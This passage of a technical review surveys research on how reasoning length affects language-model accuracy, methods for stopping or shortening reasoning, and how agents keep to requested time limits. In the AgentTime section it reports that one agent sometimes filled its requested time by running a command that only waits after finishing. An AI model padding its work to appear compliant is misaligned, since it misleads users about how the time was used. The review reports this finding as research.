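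The paper also counts how often answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and reports that the harmful changes outnumber the helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens. These counts cannot be correct as described. Each is supposed to cover every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it cannot increase as the starting budget rises, yet the number of right-to-wrong changes climbs from 31 to 83. From 12,000 tokens onwards, the paper lists 79 harmful changes and 24 helpful ones, a net loss of 55 correct answers for a model that had only about 33. Accuracy over the same range fell by 0.9 points, or about half a problem, which is also odd because the model answered each problem once, so accuracy should change by whole problems.

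The individual cases are more convincing. The researchers read 80 of the right-to-wrong changes, and in 54 the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. In one, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198. Such cases show that harmful overthinking happens, but they don't measure how often.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report much larger losses. They forced an answer at every line break in a chain of reasoning, then compared the model's final accuracy with the accuracy it would have had by stopping at its first correct answer. By stopping there, the text model Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% instead of 55.8% on GPQA, and 91.7% instead of 58.3% on the 2025 AIME. Five models that reason about images lost between 4 and 23 points, depending on the model and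 the test. Another model classified 4,842 of the failures on images. Most came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the most common cause for any combination of model and test.

Stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing the answer, and the comparison counts a lucky guess as a solved problem. On a question with four options, five independent random guesses include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA had about 125 line breaks on average. Successive answers within a chain are far from independent, so guessing inflates the result less than these figures suggest. Caldarella and colleagues also point out that models lost correct answers more often on free-form questions (24% of those they had solved at some point) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the two groups contain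 different questions, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Guessing explains little of the AIME result, since its answers are whole numbers up to 999. But a model may name the right number as one of several candidates before it has any reason to prefer it.

Simply stopping sooner did not prevent the harm. Ending the reasoning as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row shortened the chains by 70%. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions on which a model found and then lost the right answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

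### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed several tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with some irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% with long reasoning. Its reasoning included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

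Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding a few example students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for a larger or smaller reasoning budget, so any change in accuracy was an effect of the request. In the other, they drew five answers to the same question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Ranking holds the question constant, but a chain may be long because the model has already become confused. Accuracy generally declined more with length in the ranked answers. On the fruit questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, but no such decline appeared when the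 researchers set the budget. Part of the link between length and error may therefore arise because models reason for longer when they are confused.

Opus 4's accuracy did decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget, so for that model and task longer reasoning caused mistakes. But the tasks were built to produce such failures. On standard arithmetic tests in the same study, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

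In other experiments, the harm also depended on the kind of question. Models in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) recognised questions with no determinate answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time with the longest reasoning, while their accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

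### Abandoning a line of thought too soon

A long chain of reasoning can still give too little thought to any one approach. In 2025 Yue Wang and colleagues used the term "underthinking" for models that drop a line of reasoning too early. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), they found that incorrect answers on hard tests such as AIME used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between approaches 418% more often. The average stretch between switches was therefore roughly a third shorter in incorrect answers.

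A model that switches away from promising ideas too early needs to stay with them longer, and cutting its reasoning short would not help. But the figures don't show that switching causes the errors, because a model with no good approach to a problem will also switch often.

### Comparing stopping with continuing

To find out whether further reasoning helps, we have to compare two probabilities at the same point in a chain. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, call them the commitment, π, and the verdict, Φ. The commitment is the probability that the answer is correct if the model stops now. The verdict is the probability that its final answer is correct if it continues until it finishes or runs out of tokens. The accuracy gained by stopping is the difference:

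gain from stopping now = π − Φ

Researchers often train programs to predict, from a model's reasoning so far, how likely its final answer is to be right. Even a perfect forecast of this kind isn't enough to determine when the model should stop. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but answering now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second, yet the forecast would be 50% for both.

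Watching the forecast change over time doesn't help either. An accurate forecast already allows for everything likely to happen later, including the model abandoning a correct answer. If we expected the forecast to fall from 50% to 40% at the next step, it should be 40% now. An accurate forecast therefore has no predictable trend, whether reasoning is helping or hurting. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) The commitment can have a predictable trend, and π − Φ is the total decline we should expect in it between now and the end.

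A model's current answer is not enough to decide when to stop its reasoning. At 90 points where a model had the right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted into its reasoning a false statement that it had made an error and that a particular wrong answer was correct. The model was right only 32% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards. If it could continue, it ended with the right answer in 94% of cases, almost exactly as often as without the false statement. A rule that stopped as soon as the current answer changed would have kept many wrong answers that the model would otherwise have corrected.

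If the objective penalizes reasoning, the model should also stop when Φ exceeds π by less than the penalty for the remaining reasoning. This rule compares only stopping now with running to the end. Stopping a little later may be better than either, and finding that point requires backward induction.

### The selection effect in accuracy curves

Published curves of accuracy against reasoning length often include, at each length, only the chains that are still running. Zhou, Rong and Lin show how this can make longer reasoning look harmful. Suppose four chains are running and three of them have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct chains then finish. One of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among running chains falls to 50%, although no answer has changed.

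Easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, which leaves the hard ones behind. To separate this effect from real harm, we can split the change in the curve into two parts:

change in accuracy among running chains = change in the answers of chains that continue + effect of other chains finishing

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is −25 points. The researchers applied the same calculation to small reasoning models working on the harder problems in MATH-500. They stopped each chain every 512 tokens to ask for an answer, without affecting the chain. The table shows the changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

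| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Answers of chains that continue | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every case, the chains that were still running had improved. They had also improved in six other settings, although in one, which extended the reasoning to 16,384 tokens, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

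*When More Thinking Hurts* groups reasoning chains by the length at which the model stopped on its own, and reports that accuracy falls from 71.9% for chains under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000. Selection explains this evidence: harder problems take longer, so we would expect accuracy to fall even if longer reasoning never turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Selection does not explain the paper's main curve, because the researchers ran all 60 problems at every token budget. If the small decline at the end of that curve is real, it comes from making models continue past the point where they would have finished.

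### What perfect stopping could gain

Zhou, Rong and Lin also measured the harm directly. They took every chain in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer at one of the first four checkpoints, regardless of how the chain ended. From each of the resulting 379 starting points, they ran four new continuations, and 96.4% of these ended with the right answer. Continuing therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2.

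The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, only 48% of the new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98% at the other points. In a larger set of 2,936 chains, ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of the chains that found the right answer early but finished with a wrong one.

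In about one chain in ten, the model's answer changed from right to wrong at some checkpoint, but most of these chains returned to the right answer by the end. Counting every harmful change therefore overstates the damage to final answers.

The researchers measured the most that early stopping could achieve by comparing the model's answer at each checkpoint with the correct one and stopping the chain at the first match. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one, and stopping early saved 39% of the tokens. These tests used only 110 and 80 chains, respectively, so each gain amounts to two chains, and both confidence intervals start at zero.

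None of the practical stopping rules tested raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. The researchers replayed 44 versions of existing methods on the smaller model's chains and 21 on the larger one's. For example, stopping when two successive checkpoints gave the same answer cut the smaller model's average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but its accuracy fell to 65.5%. The researchers' own warning system, which was meant to detect when an answer was getting worse, also reduced accuracy. The test put some existing methods at a disadvantage because the checkpoints were about ten times as far apart as the reasoning steps those methods normally examine. Two of them never stopped a chain at their published settings.

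### Why the estimates differ

On MATH-500 the estimates roughly agree. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, Guan and colleagues found a loss of 2.8 points between the best stopping point and the end of the chain, and Zhou, Rong and Lin found that perfect stopping on the harder problems would gain 2.5 points. The large losses were on GPQA, programming, AIME and questions about images, and the replay of stopping rules covered none of these. Zhou, Rong and Lin also examined 120 chains on AIME and found none that lost an early correct answer, but the small model reached an early correct answer in only 12.

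The method of measurement explains some of the rest. Searching a chain for any point where it gives the right answer finds more harm than sampling new continuations from a correct answer and counting how many go wrong, because the search also picks up lucky answers. Luck matters less when a rule has to treat all chains on the same question alike. Guan and colleagues calculated that full reasoning gave 72% accuracy on average over their four tests, and that stopping every chain at its best cut would give about 81%. Setting the best single token limit for each question would give about 76%. That limit is chosen by average accuracy over 16 chains, so the gain of about 4 points is less likely to be luck, although choosing it still requires knowing the answers.

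Perfect stopping would reduce computation much more than it would improve accuracy. If each chain of reasoning had been stopped at the best point, the models could have matched the accuracy of full reasoning with about 14% of the tokens.

### Evidence from frontier models

All these measurements within single chains come from open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. The most capable commercial models have been tested at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Comparisons between settings avoid the selection effect if the model answers the same questions at each setting.

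More reasoning effort often helps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about which things are in front of or behind others. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy by 20.6 points. With medium and high effort, it stayed nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. At 2,048 steps, even high effort gave only 65% accuracy on equivalent versions of the same problems.

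In other cases, longer reasoning adds little accuracy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems that people solve far more reliably. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting multiplied the cost per problem by nearly 100 and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% (two problems to nine). Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The study concludes that the models fail to extract the right information from the image, which longer reasoning does not fix.

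On the same 200 questions in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high reasoning effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Even Sol did worse on some types of problem. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on stress patterns in a loaded material, a drop of two questions out of ten. One explanation the study suggests is that a model that reasons longer attends to more details of the image and misreads some of them.

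A comparison between settings shows only the net effect. Sol gained 14.5 points but may still have found and then lost the right answer on some questions, and Gemini's decline could come from longer chains that were wrong from the start. To check, researchers would have to interrupt the models' reasoning and compare the answers at that point with those from new continuations, as Zhou, Rong and Lin did with small models.

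## Making reasoning models stop at the right time

Software outside a reasoning model can cut off its reasoning at a set length, or monitor the reasoning and stop it when the answer seems settled. Developers can also train the model to reason more briefly or to follow a limit in the prompt. A cutoff is the easiest of these to add because it needs no further training.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

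Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They trained an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model reaches a token limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning. If the model is about to generate that marker too soon, the software blocks it and adds "Wait", as in the experiments with set lengths described earlier.

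Extending the reasoning in this way raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). The improvement levelled off at six additions, and blocking the marker too often could trap the model in a loop.

Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in *s1* came from the token limits. Raising a model's limit from 500 tokens to 1,000 and then 2,000 improves its accuracy because it leaves fewer problems unfinished, but only to the level it reaches without a limit. Adding "Wait" did little for the four other models Wu tested. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and the strongest model scored 77.8% with or without "Wait" and almost always repeated its answer.

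Cutoffs are more useful when a model would otherwise run out of tokens before answering. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,000 tokens for each question in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The model hit the limit in 96% of attempts, and forcing an answer at that point raised its accuracy by 56 percentage points. On AIME problems the gain was only 9 points, presumably because the model had rarely worked out the answer by then.

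Cutting every chain of reasoning at the same proportion of its length loses many correct answers. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first three-quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter.

Telling a model how long to reason may not work. Muennighoff and colleagues tried five token limits in the prompt, and their model kept to only two of them because it could not count tokens reliably. When they instead limited the number of steps, at about 100 tokens each, the model met lower limits by writing fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens hardly changed.

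### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Early exit means ending a chain of reasoning when a signal suggests the model has done enough. The software can ask for an answer at regular intervals and stop when successive answers agree. It can also look at the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens, or use a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates how likely the current answer is to be right.

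If such an estimate is accurate, a high value is enough to justify stopping. When the current answer has a 95% chance of being right, further reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 5 points, so the model should stop if that gain is worth less than the tokens needed to get it. A low value is harder to use, because the model may be about to find the answer or may never find it. An exit rule based on confidence therefore needs a token limit to end hopeless attempts. Agreement between answers is a weaker signal, and stopping after two matching answers reduced accuracy in both of the tests described earlier.

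Guan and colleagues also calculated best-case results for a third control, which decides for each question whether the model should reason at all. The table compares it with early exit and token limits, assuming that each control always makes the right choice. Accuracy with full reasoning was about 72%.

| What the control chooses | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
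|---|---|---|
| Whether to reason, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | 81% |

The order of the rows follows from the definitions. Setting a token limit to either zero or a very high number amounts to choosing whether to reason, and separate stopping points can reproduce any shared limit, so a more flexible control never does worse if it always chooses correctly. As noted earlier, luck inflates the early-exit figures most.

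The token counts probably overstate how many tokens early exit saves. They include only the reasoning, but each forced answer could run to 4,096 tokens, so a model could continue reasoning there. This may help explain a difference between two results for the same 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. In Guan and colleagues' test, the best stopping point came on average after 18% of the reasoning. When Han and colleagues kept only the first 25% and prompted the model to state its final answer, it lost more than half of its correct answers.

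Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each kind: ThinkSwitcher for deciding whether to reason, Predictive Scheduling for setting token limits, and ThinkBrake for exiting early. All three fell short of what their type of control could achieve.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Developers usually train reasoning models by having them attempt each question several times and rewarding correct answers. A length reward makes the value of a correct answer depend on how many tokens the model used. In the formulas below, *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of tokens.

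Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length *N* in the prompt and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward:

reward = C − α · |N − n|

The paper sets α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The penalty applies to answers that are too short as well as too long, which rewards the model for padding its reasoning on an easy question. It can also outweigh correctness. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct answer that takes 3,500 gets a reward of −0.02, while a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens gets 0.

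A second version treats *N* as a maximum:

reward = C · clip(α · (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit and more if it is shorter, so the model no longer has a reason to pad its answers.

At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models were 20–25 points more accurate than the same kind of model with budget forcing. The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems and 20–40% off on other subjects. Individual answers could miss by more, because overshoots and undershoots cancel in an average. The version with an exact target was about 1 point less accurate than a comparable model trained without a target, while the version with a maximum matched it.

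A length reward can also work without a target. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with the model's other correct answers to the same question:

reward = C · (1 − α · σ((n − mean)/SD))

Here the mean and standard deviation (SD) are those of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, one that is 2 SD longer earns 0.65, and one that is 2 SD shorter earns 0.95. A correct answer of any length earns more than a wrong one. Lengths are compared only within each question, so a hard question that always takes 10,000 tokens isn't penalized more than an easy one that takes 500.

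With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on simple arithmetic problems with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH-500, where it lost 1 point of accuracy, and 16% fewer on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy rose slightly.

A reward for short answers has little effect if the model never writes any. Han and colleagues sampled 500 of a model's answers to one mathematics problem and found hardly any under 1,000 tokens. So during training, they cut some of the model's own attempts short, had it answer from what remained, and gave the shortest correct answers the highest reward. On a set of olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 46.3% fewer tokens and was 4.6% more accurate.

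### A deadline as the reward

The simplest length reward is a deadline measured in tokens. A correct answer within the limit earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Earlier attempts to train models this way often reduced their accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to three problems with the learning algorithm.

The first comes from how the standard algorithm, GRPO, scores an attempt. GRPO subtracts the average reward for that question and divides by how much that question's rewards vary. With a tight limit, many attempts suddenly earn zero, which makes these estimates unreliable. Dividing by the variation across the whole batch of questions instead improved accuracy by about 3 points.

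The second problem is that the algorithm limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. This mostly affected rare words that begin a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the model explored fewer approaches. Liu and colleagues raised the limit.

The third problem is that the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts at the answer earn the same reward. At the start of training, all 16 attempts failed on nearly half of the questions, mainly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of them. The researchers discarded both kinds of question and drew replacements. Without this step, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000, because easy questions dominated its training.

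With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by over 70% and kept its original accuracy. More elaborate length penalties did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and length, though they were useful for setting the balance between the two. Tightening the limit for questions the model could already answer reliably shortened answers by another 11%.

### Penalties that are too strong or too weak

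Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models many times with length penalties of different strengths. In many cases accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with the best penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, and 19.5% with no penalty, using over 12,000. However, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well or slightly better with no penalty.

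To find out what goes wrong at each extreme, the researchers drew many answers to each problem and identified the most common one. Answers were scattered both when the penalty was too strong and when it was too weak. With too strong a penalty, the most common answer was often wrong, whereas with too weak a penalty it was right more often than at any other length. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts and spreads the other 60 over many different wrong answers. Its most common answer is right, but a single attempt will probably fail.

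The best penalty therefore depends on how people will use the model. If a program samples many answers and takes a vote, a weaker penalty may be worth the extra tokens. If the user sees only one answer, a stronger penalty may give better results with fewer tokens.

### Training for good answers at any cutoff

A model trained under one limit may have nothing useful to say if someone interrupts it earlier. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give good answers at several cutoffs. They let it reason for up to 8,000 tokens, then cut the reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and drew four answers at each point. The objective is the weighted average of the scores:

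J = P₁ · r(b₁) + P₂ · r(b₂) + … + Pₘ · r(bₘ)

Here r(b) is the expected score when the reasoning stops after *b* tokens, and *P* is the weight given to that cutoff. If the weights are the probabilities of being interrupted at each point, this is the same as maximising expected quality under an uncertain deadline.

The weights affect which chains of reasoning the training favours. The table compares three possible chains when only the final answer counts, when all four cutoffs have equal weight, and when the weights rise in proportion to length (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4).

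| Where the answer is right | Final answer only | Equal weights | Rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all four cutoffs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only at 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, a chain that reaches the right answer early and then switches to a wrong one gets a higher reward than one that reaches the right answer only at the end. Rising weights reverse this. Both versions encourage the model to reach the answer sooner, unlike an ordinary reward for the final answer.

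Scoring the answer at several cutoffs also shows where the reasoning made progress. If the answer first becomes right between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the algorithm can give most of the credit to that stretch instead of spreading it evenly over the whole chain. Qi and colleagues also trained the model separately to summarise unfinished reasoning, since a poor summary can give a wrong answer even when the reasoning so far is good.

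At every limit up to 8,000 tokens, the model did better on five mathematics tests than one trained with GRPO. Equal weights worked best at low limits, and the choice of weights made little difference at high ones. The model also beat the GRPO model when all the weight was on the final answer, so part of the improvement came from the learning method rather than the objective.

### Limits that the model can see

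A model can learn to follow a token limit in the prompt if its training reward depends on that limit. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B difficult mathematics problems with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and a written instruction about urgency. One version earned a reward only for correct answers within the requested budget. Two others earned it for any correct answer under a fixed cap. The table shows their results when the prompt requested a budget of 1,000 tokens but the software did not enforce it.

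| Training | Correct | Correct and within budget | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.7% | 0% | 7,554 |
| Correct answers, 16,000-token cap | 78.2% | 3.7% | 5,120 |
| Correct answers, 8,000-token cap | 78.6% | 28.4% | 1,892 |
| Correct answers within the requested budget | 76.5% | 73.3% | 421 |

The time-aware version was 2 points less accurate than the version trained under the 8,000-token cap, but it met the budget far more often. It also reasoned for longer when it had more time, averaging 1,409 tokens with a budget of 8,000. It used less than half of either budget. With the larger budget it did slightly worse than the ordinary version (78.4% against 79.5%), so it may have learned to be brief more than to use the available time well.

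A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why the training has to count thinking time. A learning program chose among five levels of thought, and the slowest was the most accurate. When thinking took no time during training, the program later chose the slowest level in 94% of cases and missed 79% of its deadlines. When thinking did take time during training, it chose that level in 21% of cases and missed no deadlines.

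Some companies train their models to follow such limits. Naver, a South Korean company, used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards for one of its models, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model first on exact targets and then on maximums, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Users of other commercial models can set a token budget or choose a level of effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 let them set a thinking budget, and Anthropic's task budgets, described earlier, show the model a countdown. Recent Qwen and DeepSeek models have an effort setting, as do OpenAI's. A token budget makes the cost easier to predict, but Qi and colleagues point out that users often don't know which budget is best. With an effort setting, users don't have to pick a number, but token use can still vary from question to question.

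### When a training limit becomes permanent

Developers often cap the length of attempts during training just to save computation. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that such a cap can permanently limit how much a model benefits from longer reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. The trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original on AIME problems under the same limit, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, the original model used 27,300 tokens on average, while the trained model used only about 5,000.

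When the researchers made the trained model continue with "Wait" up to four times, its AIME accuracy at the higher limit did not improve, so it hadn't simply learned to stop too soon. Accuracy fell much less on other tests. A version trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens lost only 2.2 points on GPQA at the higher limit while using less than half as many tokens as the original model.

The researchers then tried to keep the gain at low limits and avoid the loss at high ones. The table shows AIME accuracy for the original model and several versions of it.

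| Training | 8,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard, with an 8,000-token cap | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Extra penalty for answers close to the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Easier questions | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Strong penalty for departing from the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Forced answers when attempts reach the cap | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Imitating the model's own short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
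| Imitating solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

With only 60 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but no version combined the full gain at the low limit with the original accuracy at the high one. The last two rows suggest that accuracy at the high limit drops because the model learns to finish before its reasoning is complete. Both versions learned from correct solutions with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, but in the first set the model had ended its reasoning on its own, while in the second the researchers had cut it off.

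*DLER* reports a better outcome, with much shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. It used an older model, and Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test its full combination of training changes because they changed one part at a time. It is not known whether that combination would also preserve accuracy in a newer model that gains more from long reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that telling the model its budget during training might help, because it could then learn the cap as a condition of the task rather than a general habit of brevity. They found that a budget in the prompt has little effect on models without such training.

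Shorter reasoning may also be harder for people to check. None of these rewards gives credit for steps that help a reader follow the argument, so training can remove useful explanations along with repetition. Arora and Zanette recommend their method for cases where the final answer doesn't need to include the reasoning. Cutoffs, as Aggarwal and Welleck note, can interrupt the model mid-step and leave the user with an answer that the visible reasoning doesn't explain.

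## How AI agents handle time limits and unfinishable tasks

People who give an agent a long task often want to specify how long it should work. Current agents vary widely in how well they follow such requests, and an agent that stops on time may have spent much of that time doing nothing.

### Working for a requested time

AgentTime, published in October 2026, measures this with 222 tasks from 18 existing test suites, including science questions, programming, office software and machine-learning research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a line to each task asking the agent to work for a full period, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, and each requested period was typically four times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

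| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Running time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0 times longer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9 times longer |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, however long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It responded more to the request when the work was open-ended and there was always something to improve. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of about 4, 12 and 61 minutes. The difference between Fable and Astra comes mainly from the models. When each model ran in the other company's harness on a smaller set of tasks, Astra still adjusted its running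 time to the request far more than Fable did.

Astra sometimes finished on time without working until the end. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which it finished a practical task on time. In 11 it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that just waits. The instruction partly encourages this, because it calls for a full hour even if the task needs ten minutes.

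Extra time usually did not improve the result. Astra scored the same on the shortest and longest requests for 64% of tasks and higher on the longest for 23%, which leaves 13% where it scored lower. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so some of these gains and losses are probably chance. On some tasks, though, stopping early lowers the score a lot. Fable scored 36% on one computer task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

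The experiment covered three agents from two companies, all at maximum reasoning effort and with a single wording of the request. Only four tasks had a requested time of more than about eight hours. Both companies have since released newer models, which may keep time better or worse.

### Why a model has no clock of its own

A model learns from its training data how long tasks take people, and its prompt may include the current time. But it has no direct information about how fast it is running or how long it has been writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The model can't tell which of these applies from the text it is writing.

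Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, as if they were estimating how long a person would take. The two small open models' estimates were closer on average but did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also did badly at predicting which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs where the harder-looking task finished first, it was right only twice.

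The newer agents in AgentTime made smaller errors, but they too overestimated how long they would take. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Even Astra's were off by a factor of 2.9, although it could follow a requested time closely. An agent with a clock can keep checking it until an hour has passed, but the clock doesn't show how much work remains.

Estimating how long a run had taken was easier for the agents as long as its record contained timestamps, because they read the time from the record. With timestamps, Sol estimated its own running time to within about 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and those of the other two agents reached a factor of about 2.6.

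### What a visible clock changes

If missing information were the only problem, showing a model the time would solve it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested this by giving two copies of a model four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer, including the salary, holidays and start date. The software deducted speaking time at 150 words a minute, so longer messages used more time. If time ran out, there was no deal.

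GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when it was told the time limit only at the start. The rate rose to 32% when it was also shown the remaining seconds at every turn. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a clock, it reached a deal 98–100% of the time. The timed negotiations without a countdown lasted 6.7 messages on average, and five messages were enough under the tightest message limit, so the model had time to reach a deal but did not pace itself.

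Reminders to act with urgency led to more deals than a countdown did. Each message began by telling the model that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. The reminder did not include the time left, so it presumably just made the model settle sooner. It would have had the same effect with an hour to spare, so it is a poor substitute for a countdown when waiting could bring a better offer.

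Sehgal and colleagues also told models to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each message. This raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, more than a countdown did in the same round of tests. But GPT-5-mini's rate fell slightly, from 16.3% to 14.3%, while a countdown raised it to 35.3%. Across ten models and settings, showing the remaining time made a statistically significant difference in five. Some of the others almost never reached a deal under a clock, so their results are weak evidence about whether they can use one.

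Reasoning can use up an agent's time. The small model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of negotiations when it did not reason and in none when it did. When reasoning, it wrote about 2,500 tokens before each message, so it had time to send only a few.

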